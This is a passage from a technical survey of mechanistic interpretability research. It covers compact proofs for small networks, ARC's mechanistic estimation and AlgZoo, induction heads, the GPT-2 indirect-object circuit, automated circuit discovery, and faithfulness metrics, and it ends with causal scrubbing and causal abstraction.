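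Wu and colleagues found additional structure in how the neurons fit together. The matrices ρ(x) move a small set of vectors around among themselves. In the main representation for S₅, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and every group element permutes them. The network has a neuron (sometimes several that share the work) for each ordered pair of vectors b and b′, which makes 25 pairs. Together they compute

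−Σ bᵀ ρ(x⁻¹⋆z⋆y⁻¹) b′ · ReLU(aᵀ(b − b′)),

where the sum runs over all pairs and a is a fixed vector. The result depends only on x⁻¹⋆z⋆y⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when z = x⋆y. In that case the products bᵀb′ are largest for pairs with b = b′. These would lower the score most because of the minus sign, but for them the ReLU factor is zero. This is roughly why the right answer scores highest, and Wu and colleagues proved it rigorously for certain representations.

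Their account also explains a difference that the earlier accounts could not. S₅ has two irreducible representations of dimension four, and networks learn one of them much more often than the other. The smallest suitable set of vectors has five members for the common representation and ten for the rare one, so the common one needs at least 25 neurons and the rare one at least 100.

### Explanations as short proofs

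Wu and colleagues compared the three accounts using a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The method is based on the idea that someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it works without trying every input. The theorem to prove has the form "this network answers at least a fraction b of all inputs correctly". Its proof consists of a program that calculates b from the weights and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, the program never returns a number above the true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of steps the program takes.

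Running a network on every input proves its exact accuracy but takes the most steps, while a program that always returns zero is a short but useless proof. An explanation is valuable to the extent that it leads to proofs between these extremes, with a bound close to the true accuracy and far fewer steps than checking every input. The method thus measures coverage and compression together. The proof must assume that whatever the explanation leaves out is as harmful as it could be, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation.

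They tried the method on transformers that output the largest of K numbers. In the main experiment, K was 4 and the numbers ran from 0 to 63, which makes 16.8 million possible sequences. They trained 151 of these networks from different random starting weights. Each had one attention head and no MLP layer, and on average they answered 99.92% of sequences correctly. The head attends more to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one, and copies what it attends to into the output.

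Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use this understanding to different degrees. One of the simplest relies on attention taking a weighted average. If the network answers correctly when the small numbers in a sequence are all set to the same value, for each small value in that sequence, it must also answer correctly when they are mixed. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers. Proofs that need less computation also use the steady rise in attention, or replace a whole matrix with its dominant pattern and a limit on the error. The table gives some of their results.

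| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% (exact) |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers together and bound parts of the network separately | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also replace two matrices with their dominant patterns | 2²¹ | 61.0% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Reducing the operations further lowers the guaranteed accuracy much more. Among proofs that rely on the dominant pattern of the attention matrix, the guarantee tended to be better for networks in which this pattern was more dominant. So the bound reflects how faithful the explanation is, as well as how much computation the proof uses.

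Gross and colleagues also identified the main obstacle, which is small errors with no known structure. In their networks, the dominant pattern in the attention matrix was about 620 times stronger than the next one, so ignoring the rest should hardly matter. But when they separately simplified each of the matrices that multiply to form the attention matrix, and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed practically nothing. For example, ten thousand random errors of ±0.001 typically add up to about 0.1, because most of them cancel, but a proof that uses no information about how they combine must allow for 10.

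They suspect that such errors often cancel for no short, understandable reason other than that they look random. If so, even a correct explanation of a deep network may not yield a useful proof. The method also requires a formal definition of success, which is easy to write for finding the largest of four numbers but hard to write for continuing a film review sensibly.

### What the proofs showed about the group networks

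Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅ and used two of the explanations to calculate guarantees for each network. The explanation based on cosets gave a guarantee of 0% for every network. The one based on Wu and colleagues' own sets of vectors gave an average guarantee of 50.4%, with about half the networks near 100% and the other half at 0%. The proof took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.2 seconds for checking every input.

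Wu and colleagues inspected the networks without a useful guarantee and found that many used a different mechanism. In some, the vector a varied between pairs, and in others some pairs of vectors had no neuron. They suspect that the networks with missing pairs approximate the full sum with a smaller one, much as numerical integration approximates the area under a curve using a limited number of points. Yip and colleagues (2024) had already found that ReLU neurons do this in modular-addition networks, and had used the finding to calculate limits on the error with little computation. That result addresses a gap left by Nanda and colleagues, who described the neurons by fitted polynomials.

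To compute the zeros for the coset explanation, Wu and colleagues had to turn an informal explanation by Stander and colleagues into a proof, and they acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary. A poor guarantee is therefore not strong evidence that an explanation is false. Stander and colleagues had supported their explanation with a series of causal interventions, but when Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network that could not work by cosets, the results still favoured cosets. Passing such tests may therefore prove little, although failing them can refute an explanation. A tight guarantee, by contrast, is strong support because nobody can obtain one by accident.

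### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggested that replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour might be one way to avoid the accumulation of errors. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded their project, has made such estimates its main goal. Gabriel Wu's *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024), an early attempt, applied the idea to the same kind of task by estimating the average probability that a network gives to the largest of its inputs.

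ARC calls these calculations mechanistic estimates. They deduce a network's accuracy from its weights, without running it on examples and generalising from the results. They can be crude. For a network with ten possible answers, 10% is already a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy. The main alternative is random sampling, running the network on randomly chosen inputs and counting the correct answers. ARC compares the average squared error of the two methods when both use the same amount of compute. Its central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any amount of compute, some mechanistic method does at least as well as sampling if it is given suitable advice about the network's structure.

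Sampling is hard to improve on as a way to estimate a network's accuracy. If the accuracy is 95%, 10,000 random inputs give it to within about 0.2 percentage points, without any understanding of the network. Sampling works much worse for rare events, since a million samples will probably miss a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs. ARC cares about such failures because it hopes to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic and then train the system until the estimate is acceptably low.

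*Competing with sampling*, a 2025 essay from ARC, drops the usual requirement that people be able to understand an explanation. The explanation of a network may be as large and as incomprehensible as the network itself, because an algorithm will read it. Estimates of this kind also lack the certainty of a proof. An estimate for one network can be right by luck, so researchers have to test a method on many networks.

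### AlgZoo

In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters (individual weights) that perform simple tasks on sequences. ARC intended it as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand large networks completely. The largest network in the collection that ARC believes it "more-or-less" fully understands has 32 parameters.

The best-studied family consists of recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They read one number at a time and update a small set of neurons at each step. The smallest version in ARC's account has two neurons and ten parameters. It reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one, and it errs on about one in 13,000 random inputs.

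A perfect version that ARC built by hand shows how it works. After the network reads the first number, x₀, one neuron contains x₀ if it is positive and the other contains −x₀ if it is negative. The next step combines these values with the second number, x₁, to give ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁), only one of which can be above zero. For the inputs 3 and 1, the neurons then contain 0 and 2. The output matrix turns these into logits of −2 for the first position and 2 for the second, so the network correctly picks the second.

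The trained network does nearly the same thing. The difference between its two logits always has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with positive coefficients that depend on which neurons are active. Where the two inputs are close, a₀ and a₁ agree to about one part in 2¹¹. This mismatch slightly tilts the line at which the network changes its answer. About 1 in 2π × 2¹¹ inputs, or 1 in 13,000, fall between this line and the correct one, which matches the measured error rate. Estimating the error rate this precisely by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

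ARC also scores this explanation by surprise accounting. Each fact about the weights that has to be checked adds bits according to how unlikely it is to hold by chance, with one bit equal to one coin toss. The signs of the ten parameters and the sizes of four of them add 14 bits, four comparisons of coefficients add 4, and the two close matches add 22, for a total of 40. ARC counts an explanation as full understanding if its total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. It considers 40 bits a plausible match but did not measure the selection, so this verdict is partly a judgement.

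The method used for the ten-parameter network goes through every combination of active neurons, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with sequence length. For the 32-parameter version, which reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate, the researchers reduced the work by using approximate symmetries in the weights and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling.

The next network ARC studied in depth has 16 neurons and 432 parameters. It reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. ARC looked for features in it, much as researchers do in large models, and worked out what five of the neurons compute. One computes the largest number up to the step before last. Others find the largest number while leaving out one particular position, then subtract the most recent number. Leaving out a position lowers the maximum only if that position held the largest number, and the new maximum is then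 the second-largest number. ARC also built a network by hand with 22 neurons and all ten of these features, which is 99% accurate.

The researchers still do not consider the trained network explained. Most of its other eleven neurons have connections too dense to read this way. Writing a program that solves the task is much easier than showing that the network runs that program, and they could not match most of the network's neurons with those of the handmade version. They also ignored approximation errors, which grow as the neurons become more complex. Most importantly, they could not turn what they knew into a good estimate of the network's accuracy.

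ARC invited others to find a method that estimates this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling, and said it would consider success on most of the larger networks a major breakthrough. Volunteers soon made some progress. One found a formula, based on the two largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared, that explains 99% of the variance in the activations of four neurons. The volunteer considered this far from a complete explanation.

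### Estimating networks that have learned nothing

ARC has had more success with untrained networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of networks made only of MLP layers over random inputs. Their algorithm describes the activations in each layer by summary statistics called cumulants, which include averages, correlations between neurons, and measures of how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. It calculates how each layer changes these statistics until it reaches the output. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling over a very wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100, and its advantage grew for rarer events.

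These results show that deduction from weights can beat sampling, but a random network contains no learned algorithm. AIcrowd, which runs a public contest with ARC to improve the method, describes estimates for trained networks as the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard". Even random networks become difficult when they are deep. The contest's first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. In August 2026, a contestant who blogs as jamesrahenry reported that purely analytical methods had lost to carefully designed sampling. One team had calculated that even a perfect version of the standard analytical method would have placed only about fifth. His own measurements suggested that analysis does better on wider and shallower networks. The second phase, which closes on 17 October 2026, will test this on networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons.

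## Circuits found by intervening on trained language models

The methods used to explain a network with a few hundred parameters do not yet scale to GPT-2 small, which has 124 million. Researchers who study trained language models therefore choose one narrow behaviour, intervene on the network's parts one after another, and keep the parts that matter for that behaviour.

### Induction heads

The simplest circuit found this way consists of two attention heads in different layers, which together continue a sequence that has already occurred in the text. Elhage and colleagues discovered it in two-layer attention-only models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues then looked for it in 34 transformers of different sizes (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022).

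In the text "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", a model might split the surname into the tokens "Durs" and "ley". In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about the token there, so the vector at "ley" also records that the preceding token was "Durs". In the later layer, the induction head at the final "Durs" attends to positions whose vectors record a preceding "Durs", such as the position of "ley". It copies "ley" to the final position and raises that token's logit.

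One layer is not enough, because the vector at "ley" contains nothing about its neighbour until a head has acted. The rule also works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore identify induction heads by testing them on repeated sequences of random tokens. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying).

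Olsson and colleagues also proposed the much broader hypothesis that induction heads produce most of a model's in-context learning. By in-context learning they mean that a model predicts later tokens better than earlier ones, which they measured as the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th. The heads and this ability appear suddenly and at the same time during training, and ablating the heads in small models greatly reduced the ability. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but they had mainly correlational evidence that the heads produce most in-context learning in large models.

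*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the causal evidence to somewhat larger models, using artificial token sequences with a repeating structure. Ablating all the induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, while ablating the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance. This is good evidence that induction heads matter for predicting repeated patterns, but it does not settle how much they contribute to in-context learning on ordinary text.

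### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They argue that the model finds it roughly as a person could, by listing the names so far, discarding the one that occurs twice and giving the one that remains.

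They measured the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, a difference at which the model assigns "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John". The model gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

Ordinary activation patching replaces a head's output for everything downstream, so it cannot distinguish a head that writes the answer itself from one that passes information to another head that does. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate the two. They run the model on the original sentence but substitute one head's activation from a sentence with three unrelated names, only along a chosen path from that head to a receiver. The path may go through MLP layers but not through other attention heads. The model then computes everything after the receiver as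 usual. If the logit difference falls, the path carries information used in the task.

Wang and colleagues started with the logits as the receiver and worked backwards. Three heads in the later layers, called name movers, raised the logit difference most. They act at the final position, attend mostly to "Mary" and copy what they attend to. To check the copying, the team took the vectors at name tokens early in the network, multiplied them by a name mover's matrices and converted the results to logits. The name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. Two further heads, the negative name movers, work the same way but lower the name's logit. Wang and colleagues guess that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

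To find out why the name movers attend to Mary and not to John, the team next made the name movers' queries the receiver. (A head's query is the vector that determines what it attends to from a given position.) Four heads stood out, which they called S-inhibition heads, with S for the subject, John. These heads attend from the final position to the second "John" and change the name movers' queries so that the name movers attend less to John. They transmit both the name and the position where it first occurred, and the position has more effect.

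That position comes from the second "John", where duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and induction heads, working with previous-token heads, attend to the token just after the first "John". When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of both types of head with output from sentences where the position signal was different, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Using output from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. So the heads pass on the position of "John", a role that the induction heads' behaviour on repeated text would not have suggested.

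A seventh class, the backup name movers, brings the circuit to 26 of the model's 144 heads. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda thought it might be only the third well-understood circuit in a real model.

### Three criteria and their scores

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by ablating every head outside it, replacing each activation with its average over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names. This keeps the information that a name should come next but removes information about which one. Let M be the full model, C the circuit and F the average logit difference. A ∖ B means A without the parts in B.

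Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. It was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

A circuit can pass this test and still miss half of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, and either is enough to give the answer. A researcher who finds only one will measure perfect faithfulness. Circuit completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when the researcher removes the same parts from both. For every subset K of the circuit,

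|F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)|

should be small. If K is the whole of the circuit the researcher found, C ∖ K can do nothing, while M ∖ K still gives the right answer with the other copy, and the difference is large. There are too many subsets to try them all. The difference was small for random subsets and for whole classes of heads, but a search that picked heads one at a time to maximise it found subsets with differences of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference.

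Minimality requires every head v in the circuit to matter in at least one situation. For some subset K that does not contain v,

|F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)|

should be large. Every head passed, but for some the effect was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

Wang and colleagues also scored a simpler circuit without the negative and backup name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, so it was at least as faithful as the full circuit, but tests on random subsets easily showed that it was incomplete. Measuring faithfulness alone would therefore have given no reason to prefer the full circuit, even though it was the better explanation.

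The circuit leaves a good deal out. Wang and colleagues intervened only on attention heads and let the MLP layers run normally. The model could still do the task when they removed any one MLP layer other than the first, but it failed when they removed all the MLP layers after the first. They also did not explain how the S-inhibition heads find the second "John", or how the induction heads come to supply a position.

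Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict an error. If the model relies on finding the duplicated name, repeating Mary's name as well as John's should confuse it. With the sentence "Mary had a good day" inserted in the middle, GPT-2 small preferred John, the wrong answer, 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence mentioned John. The prediction held on new cases, though they admit that someone could have found the error without the circuit.

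### Automating the search

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the selection of connections, which had taken a great deal of patching by hand. A researcher still chooses the behaviour, writes the prompts and corrupted versions of them, and decides what counts as a part of the model. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each part, it takes the incoming connections (edges) one at a time and replaces the activation each carries with its value from the corrupted prompt. It then measures the change in the model's predictions as the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold τ, ACDC permanently deletes the edge.

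One test of ACDC used the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. Conmy and colleagues also report that the results depended heavily on the choice of corrupted prompts and, in one case, on the order in which the algorithm tried the edges.

ACDC runs the model again for every edge, while attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It estimates the effect of patching an activation as (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a, where a is the activation in the original run, a′ is the activation in the corrupted run, and m is the measure of behaviour. This needs two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass to compute the gradients. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied the method to edges and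 recovered known circuits better than ACDC did, averaged over the paper's tasks.

The estimate assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change, which is often false. Suppose a neuron outputs ReLU(x), and patching moves x from −1 to 1. The output rises from 0 to 1, but the gradient at −1 is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect. Averaging the gradient from −1 to 1 gives 0.5, and multiplying by the change of 2 gives the correct answer, 1. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka credit Hanna and colleagues with adding this averaging, known as integrated gradients, to edge attribution patching. The combination, EAP-IG, is now a common choice. Researchers are also trying learned search. *MechRL* (2026) reports that a single pruning policy trained on twelve behaviours of GPT-2 small also found a faithful circuit for a behaviour not included in its training.

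Attribution methods produce a ranking of edges, so researchers need a rule for where to stop. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual one, which is to take the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target faithfulness, typically at least 80%. They define the score as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with every edge ablated. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 in the full model, 0.5 with everything ablated and 2.9 with only the circuit intact. Then f = (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.8, and the circuit just qualifies. The score can go above 1. A circuit that leaves out the negative name movers might have a logit difference of 4.1, which gives f = 1.2, and this is also a failure to reproduce the model.

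### Other parts take over

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by accident. They ablated all three name movers at once and expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Heads that had contributed little before now copied "Mary" to the output. The team added eight of them to the circuit. They suspected that the backups arose from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy.

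McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, showed that dropout cannot be the whole explanation. They studied a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model trained without dropout, using factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each layer they measured a direct effect, the amount the layer's output alone adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer, and a total effect, the change in that logit after they ablated the layer. For most prompts and layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation can also disrupt later layers.

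The later layers were compensating, though usually only partially. In one example, after the team ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred answer's logit, lowered it less. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same phenomenon across several families of models on ordinary training text, where it was imperfect and noisy. Part of the effect comes from the last step before the logits, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. When a head's output disappears, this rescaling can make everything else larger.

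Because of self-repair, a small effect after ablation is poor evidence that a part is unimportant. The name movers do most of the copying in the intact model, yet they nearly fail the first half of Craver's test, which requires that intervening on a part changes the behaviour. Path patching to the logits detects them because it measures their direct effect, without letting other heads compensate. But it misses the backup heads, which do little until something else fails. An account of the model needs to include the backup heads only if it covers what the model would do after damage, and not just how it normally answers.

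### How the score depends on the ablation

The 87% figure for the indirect-object circuit is also less reliable than it looks. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. Researchers can ablate whole parts, single edges or complete paths. They can replace activations with zeros, noise, averages or activations from another prompt, either at every token or only at selected ones.

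Miller and colleagues recalculated the score with several of these options. Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised it substantially, and the median was well over 100% when they ablated edges at the token positions that the circuit specifies. They thought this version best represented Wang and colleagues' hypothesis. Ablating at all positions lowered the score, and some combinations gave values below zero.

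The percentage a circuit recovers also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing its logit difference by the model's. If the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 2 and 1, the circuit recovers 50% on the first and 200% on the second, for an average of 125%. Averaging the logit differences first gives 1.5 out of 2.25, or 67%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave the lower score in their case too. Scores on individual prompts varied enormously, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so part of the good average came from very high and very low scores cancelling out.

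Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task, and they do not single out one of these procedures as correct. Replacing activations with zeros also destroys the information that a name should come next, so a circuit that still does the task must include the parts that work this out. Replacing them with averages over sentences with other names preserves that information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names.

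They demonstrated this on a tiny transformer compiled from a written program, so the correct circuit was known. One of its edges carried only token positions. These are the same in the original and corrupted prompts, so patching between the prompts doesn't affect the edge, and the circuit can do without it. Replacing the edge's value with zeros removes the positions, so the circuit needs the edge under zero ablation. Conmy and colleagues had searched using patching but scored the results against a circuit that is correct for zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation for searching and scoring, all three search methods they tried recovered the circuit perfectly.

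They advised describing the procedure exactly and testing a circuit in the terms in which it is stated. Researchers still use different procedures. *MechRL* runs the model on the original prompt and corrupts every edge outside the circuit, so information about the answer can flow only through the circuit. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models with up to 4 billion parameters, instead starts from the corrupted prompt and restores the circuit's edges. It scores each pair of prompts, averages the scores and accepts the smallest circuit that reaches 85%. Scores from the two procedures are not comparable.

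### Statistical tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, avoided choosing a threshold by turning the idea of a circuit into three strict tests:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the full model as the other way round.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the remaining network's performance should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
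- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

Two circuits that researchers had built into compiled transformers passed all three tests. Of four circuits found in trained models, the induction circuit passed independence and minimality, a circuit that completes Python documentation passed only minimality, and the indirect-object and greater-than circuits passed none. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the indirect-object circuit, and about half from the greater-than circuit, without much change in faithfulness.

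These tests are demanding. A circuit fails equivalence if its logit difference is too low on nearly every prompt, however small the shortfall. Shi and colleagues therefore also compared the circuits with random ones, and found that the indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. They concluded that the published circuits are "far from being random subnetworks", which seems right. The circuits cover the right region of the network, but include some unnecessary edges and omit some necessary ones.

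*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) goes further in defending circuits. It lists circuits found in language models and concludes that computation by specialised circuits is a core operating principle of such models. But the list includes the indirect-object and greater-than circuits, the two that failed every strict test. These circuits are good evidence that some parts of a model matter much more than others for a task, but weaker evidence that a model's abilities in general divide into separate circuits.

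### Whether circuits hold for other prompts

A circuit found on 15 sentence templates may not explain how the model handles other templates. Rai and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They wrote variants of four tasks, for example with three people instead of two or in the passive instead of the active voice, and found a separate circuit for each variant. Then they measured how faithful each circuit was on the other variant's prompts. Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. Circuits for the indirect-object task transferred less often, with 3 of 21 pairs transferring in both directions and 4 in neither. All nine pairs transferred in both directions for continuing a repeated sequence, the behaviour associated with induction heads.

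Some failures were large. In one task, the model reads which object is in which box and then must name the contents of one box. A circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. One-way transfer is harder to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other.

Rai and colleagues also showed that a circuit with a high score can contain two separate mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box task, and the box-task circuit scored 0.12 on addition. When they ran one search on both sets of prompts together, they got a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Nearly all its edges were also in at least one of the separate circuits. To avoid this, they group prompts by which edges matter for them before starting the search. They treat the groups as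 hypotheses about different mechanisms, and these hypotheses still need testing.

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) points out that circuits with different edges can implement the same algorithm. It proposes measuring how much a model's circuit varies across inputs, and treats the circuit's stability as a sign of how well the model generalises.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, asked whether a circuit is specific to its task. They found circuits for single prompts across five models and six tasks, then collected the parts that recurred in at least half of a task's prompts. When the parts were attention heads and whole MLP layers, these shared parts made up a median of 88.6% of each prompt's circuit. But ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating the circuit of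 a different task. When the parts were single neurons, the damage from ablation was specific to the task, but the shared neurons made up only 3.9% of a typical prompt's circuit.

The result for heads and MLP layers partly reflects the size of the parts removed. These circuits consisted largely of MLP layers, and removing an entire layer of thousands of neurons will probably harm any task. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers intact, so the finding does not directly apply to their circuit. A more general worry comes from Li and Subramani's comparison of two search methods, EAP-IG and a variant called relevance patching. They measured overlap by dividing the number of parts two circuits share by the number that appear in either circuit. The two methods' circuits for the same task scored only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks scored 0.56, so changing the search method altered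 the circuit more than changing the task did.

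## When several explanations pass the same causal test

If two search methods find different circuits for the same task, one circuit may be wrong, or both may fit the evidence equally well. A list of heads and edges does little to show which is the case, because it doesn't specify what each part computes. Researchers usually describe those computations in words, and two formal methods test that description as well as the circuit. In both, the researcher writes the hypothesis as a small algorithm and specifies which part of the network holds each of the algorithm's intermediate values.

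### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes one method. For example, a network might read three numbers and report whether the first or the second is above 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the results, and part C is irrelevant. If this is right, the researcher can swap A's activations between the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) without making the output worse, because the first number is above 3 in both. The researcher can also replace C's activation with its activation on any other input.

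Causal scrubbing makes all such replacements at once, working backwards from the output. For each part in the hypothesis, it picks a random input that agrees with the current one on whatever the part supposedly computes. Parts that supposedly don't matter get their activations from unrelated inputs. The researcher then measures how much the loss rises. A score of 100% means no rise, and 0% means the loss is as high as it would be with shuffled labels.

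The team tested a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They thought two heads check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, while a third checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative. A version of this hypothesis that also specified where the first two heads get their information scored 88%, and one that did the same for the third head scored 84%. A version that specified both scored 72%.

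The standard account of induction heads did much worse, scoring 35% in a two-layer attention-only model on text where induction often helps. The score rose to 86% after the team let the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and allowed information to flow along several more paths.

A high score does not guarantee that a hypothesis is right. If two properties always occur together in the dataset, scrubbing cannot distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other. Incomplete hypotheses can also score too well. The negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit lower the right answer's logit, so if a hypothesis omits them, scrambling their activations improves performance and can hide the damage from other omissions.

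Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the post, later wrote that its main contribution was negative results about interpretability, which helped convince the team to abandon the field. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size. Another commenter replied that the method had worked fairly well on toy models, including networks for modular arithmetic.

### Causal abstraction and the three-number sum

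Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed the other method in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. Suppose a network adds three digits x, y and z, and the hypothesis is that it first computes S = x + y at some location L and then adds z. The researcher chooses a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6). In the algorithm, replacing the base's S = 3 with the source's S = 9 changes the output from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. In the network, the researcher copies the activation at L from the source run into the base run. If the network now outputs 12 as well, it agrees with the algorithm on this pair of inputs. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention, and in the network it is the same operation as activation patching.

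Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of pairs on which the algorithm and the network agree:

IIA = (1/|D|) Σ 1[N(b, L ← s) = H(b, S ← s)]

Here D is a set of pairs (b, s), where b is the base input and s is the source input. N(b, L ← s) is the network's output on b with the activation at L taken from its run on s, and H(b, S ← s) is the algorithm's output after the matching swap. The bracket is 1 if the outputs are equal and 0 otherwise, so agreement on 870 of 1,000 pairs gives an IIA of 0.87. If the outputs agree for every possible intervention, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

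The pair above is a poor test because a network that adds y and z first would output 1 + 11 = 12 after the swap, and so would a network that adds x and z first. With (4, 6, 9) as the source, the three orders would give different outputs, namely 13, 16 and 15.

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) compared these orders in GPT-2 small, trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Up to the fourth layer, the model represented each number separately, and by the eleventh layer it had computed the total. In between, no order fitted perfectly. The best fit was adding x and y first, probably because the model has no access to z while it processes y. Another algorithm, whose only intermediate value is the total, had an IIA of 1 at every layer. We learn almost nothing about the mechanism from a perfect score if the algorithm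 could not have failed, and this one could not, because swapping everything that determines the answer is bound to swap the answer.

A network may spread a variable over many neurons. To find such variables, Pîslar and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). DAS rotates the activation vector and swaps only some of the rotated coordinates. It chooses the rotation by gradient descent, so that the swaps have the effect the algorithm predicts. In one of the 2023 paper's experiments, DAS found a representation that perfectly matched the algorithm's variable for whether one word entails another. But this representation could be split into representations of the individual words, so even a perfect match was compatible with a rather different account of what the network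 stores.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes causal scrubbing, path patching, steering and several other methods within a single theory. Doubts about what causal abstraction can establish therefore apply to much of the field.

### Exhaustive search in small networks

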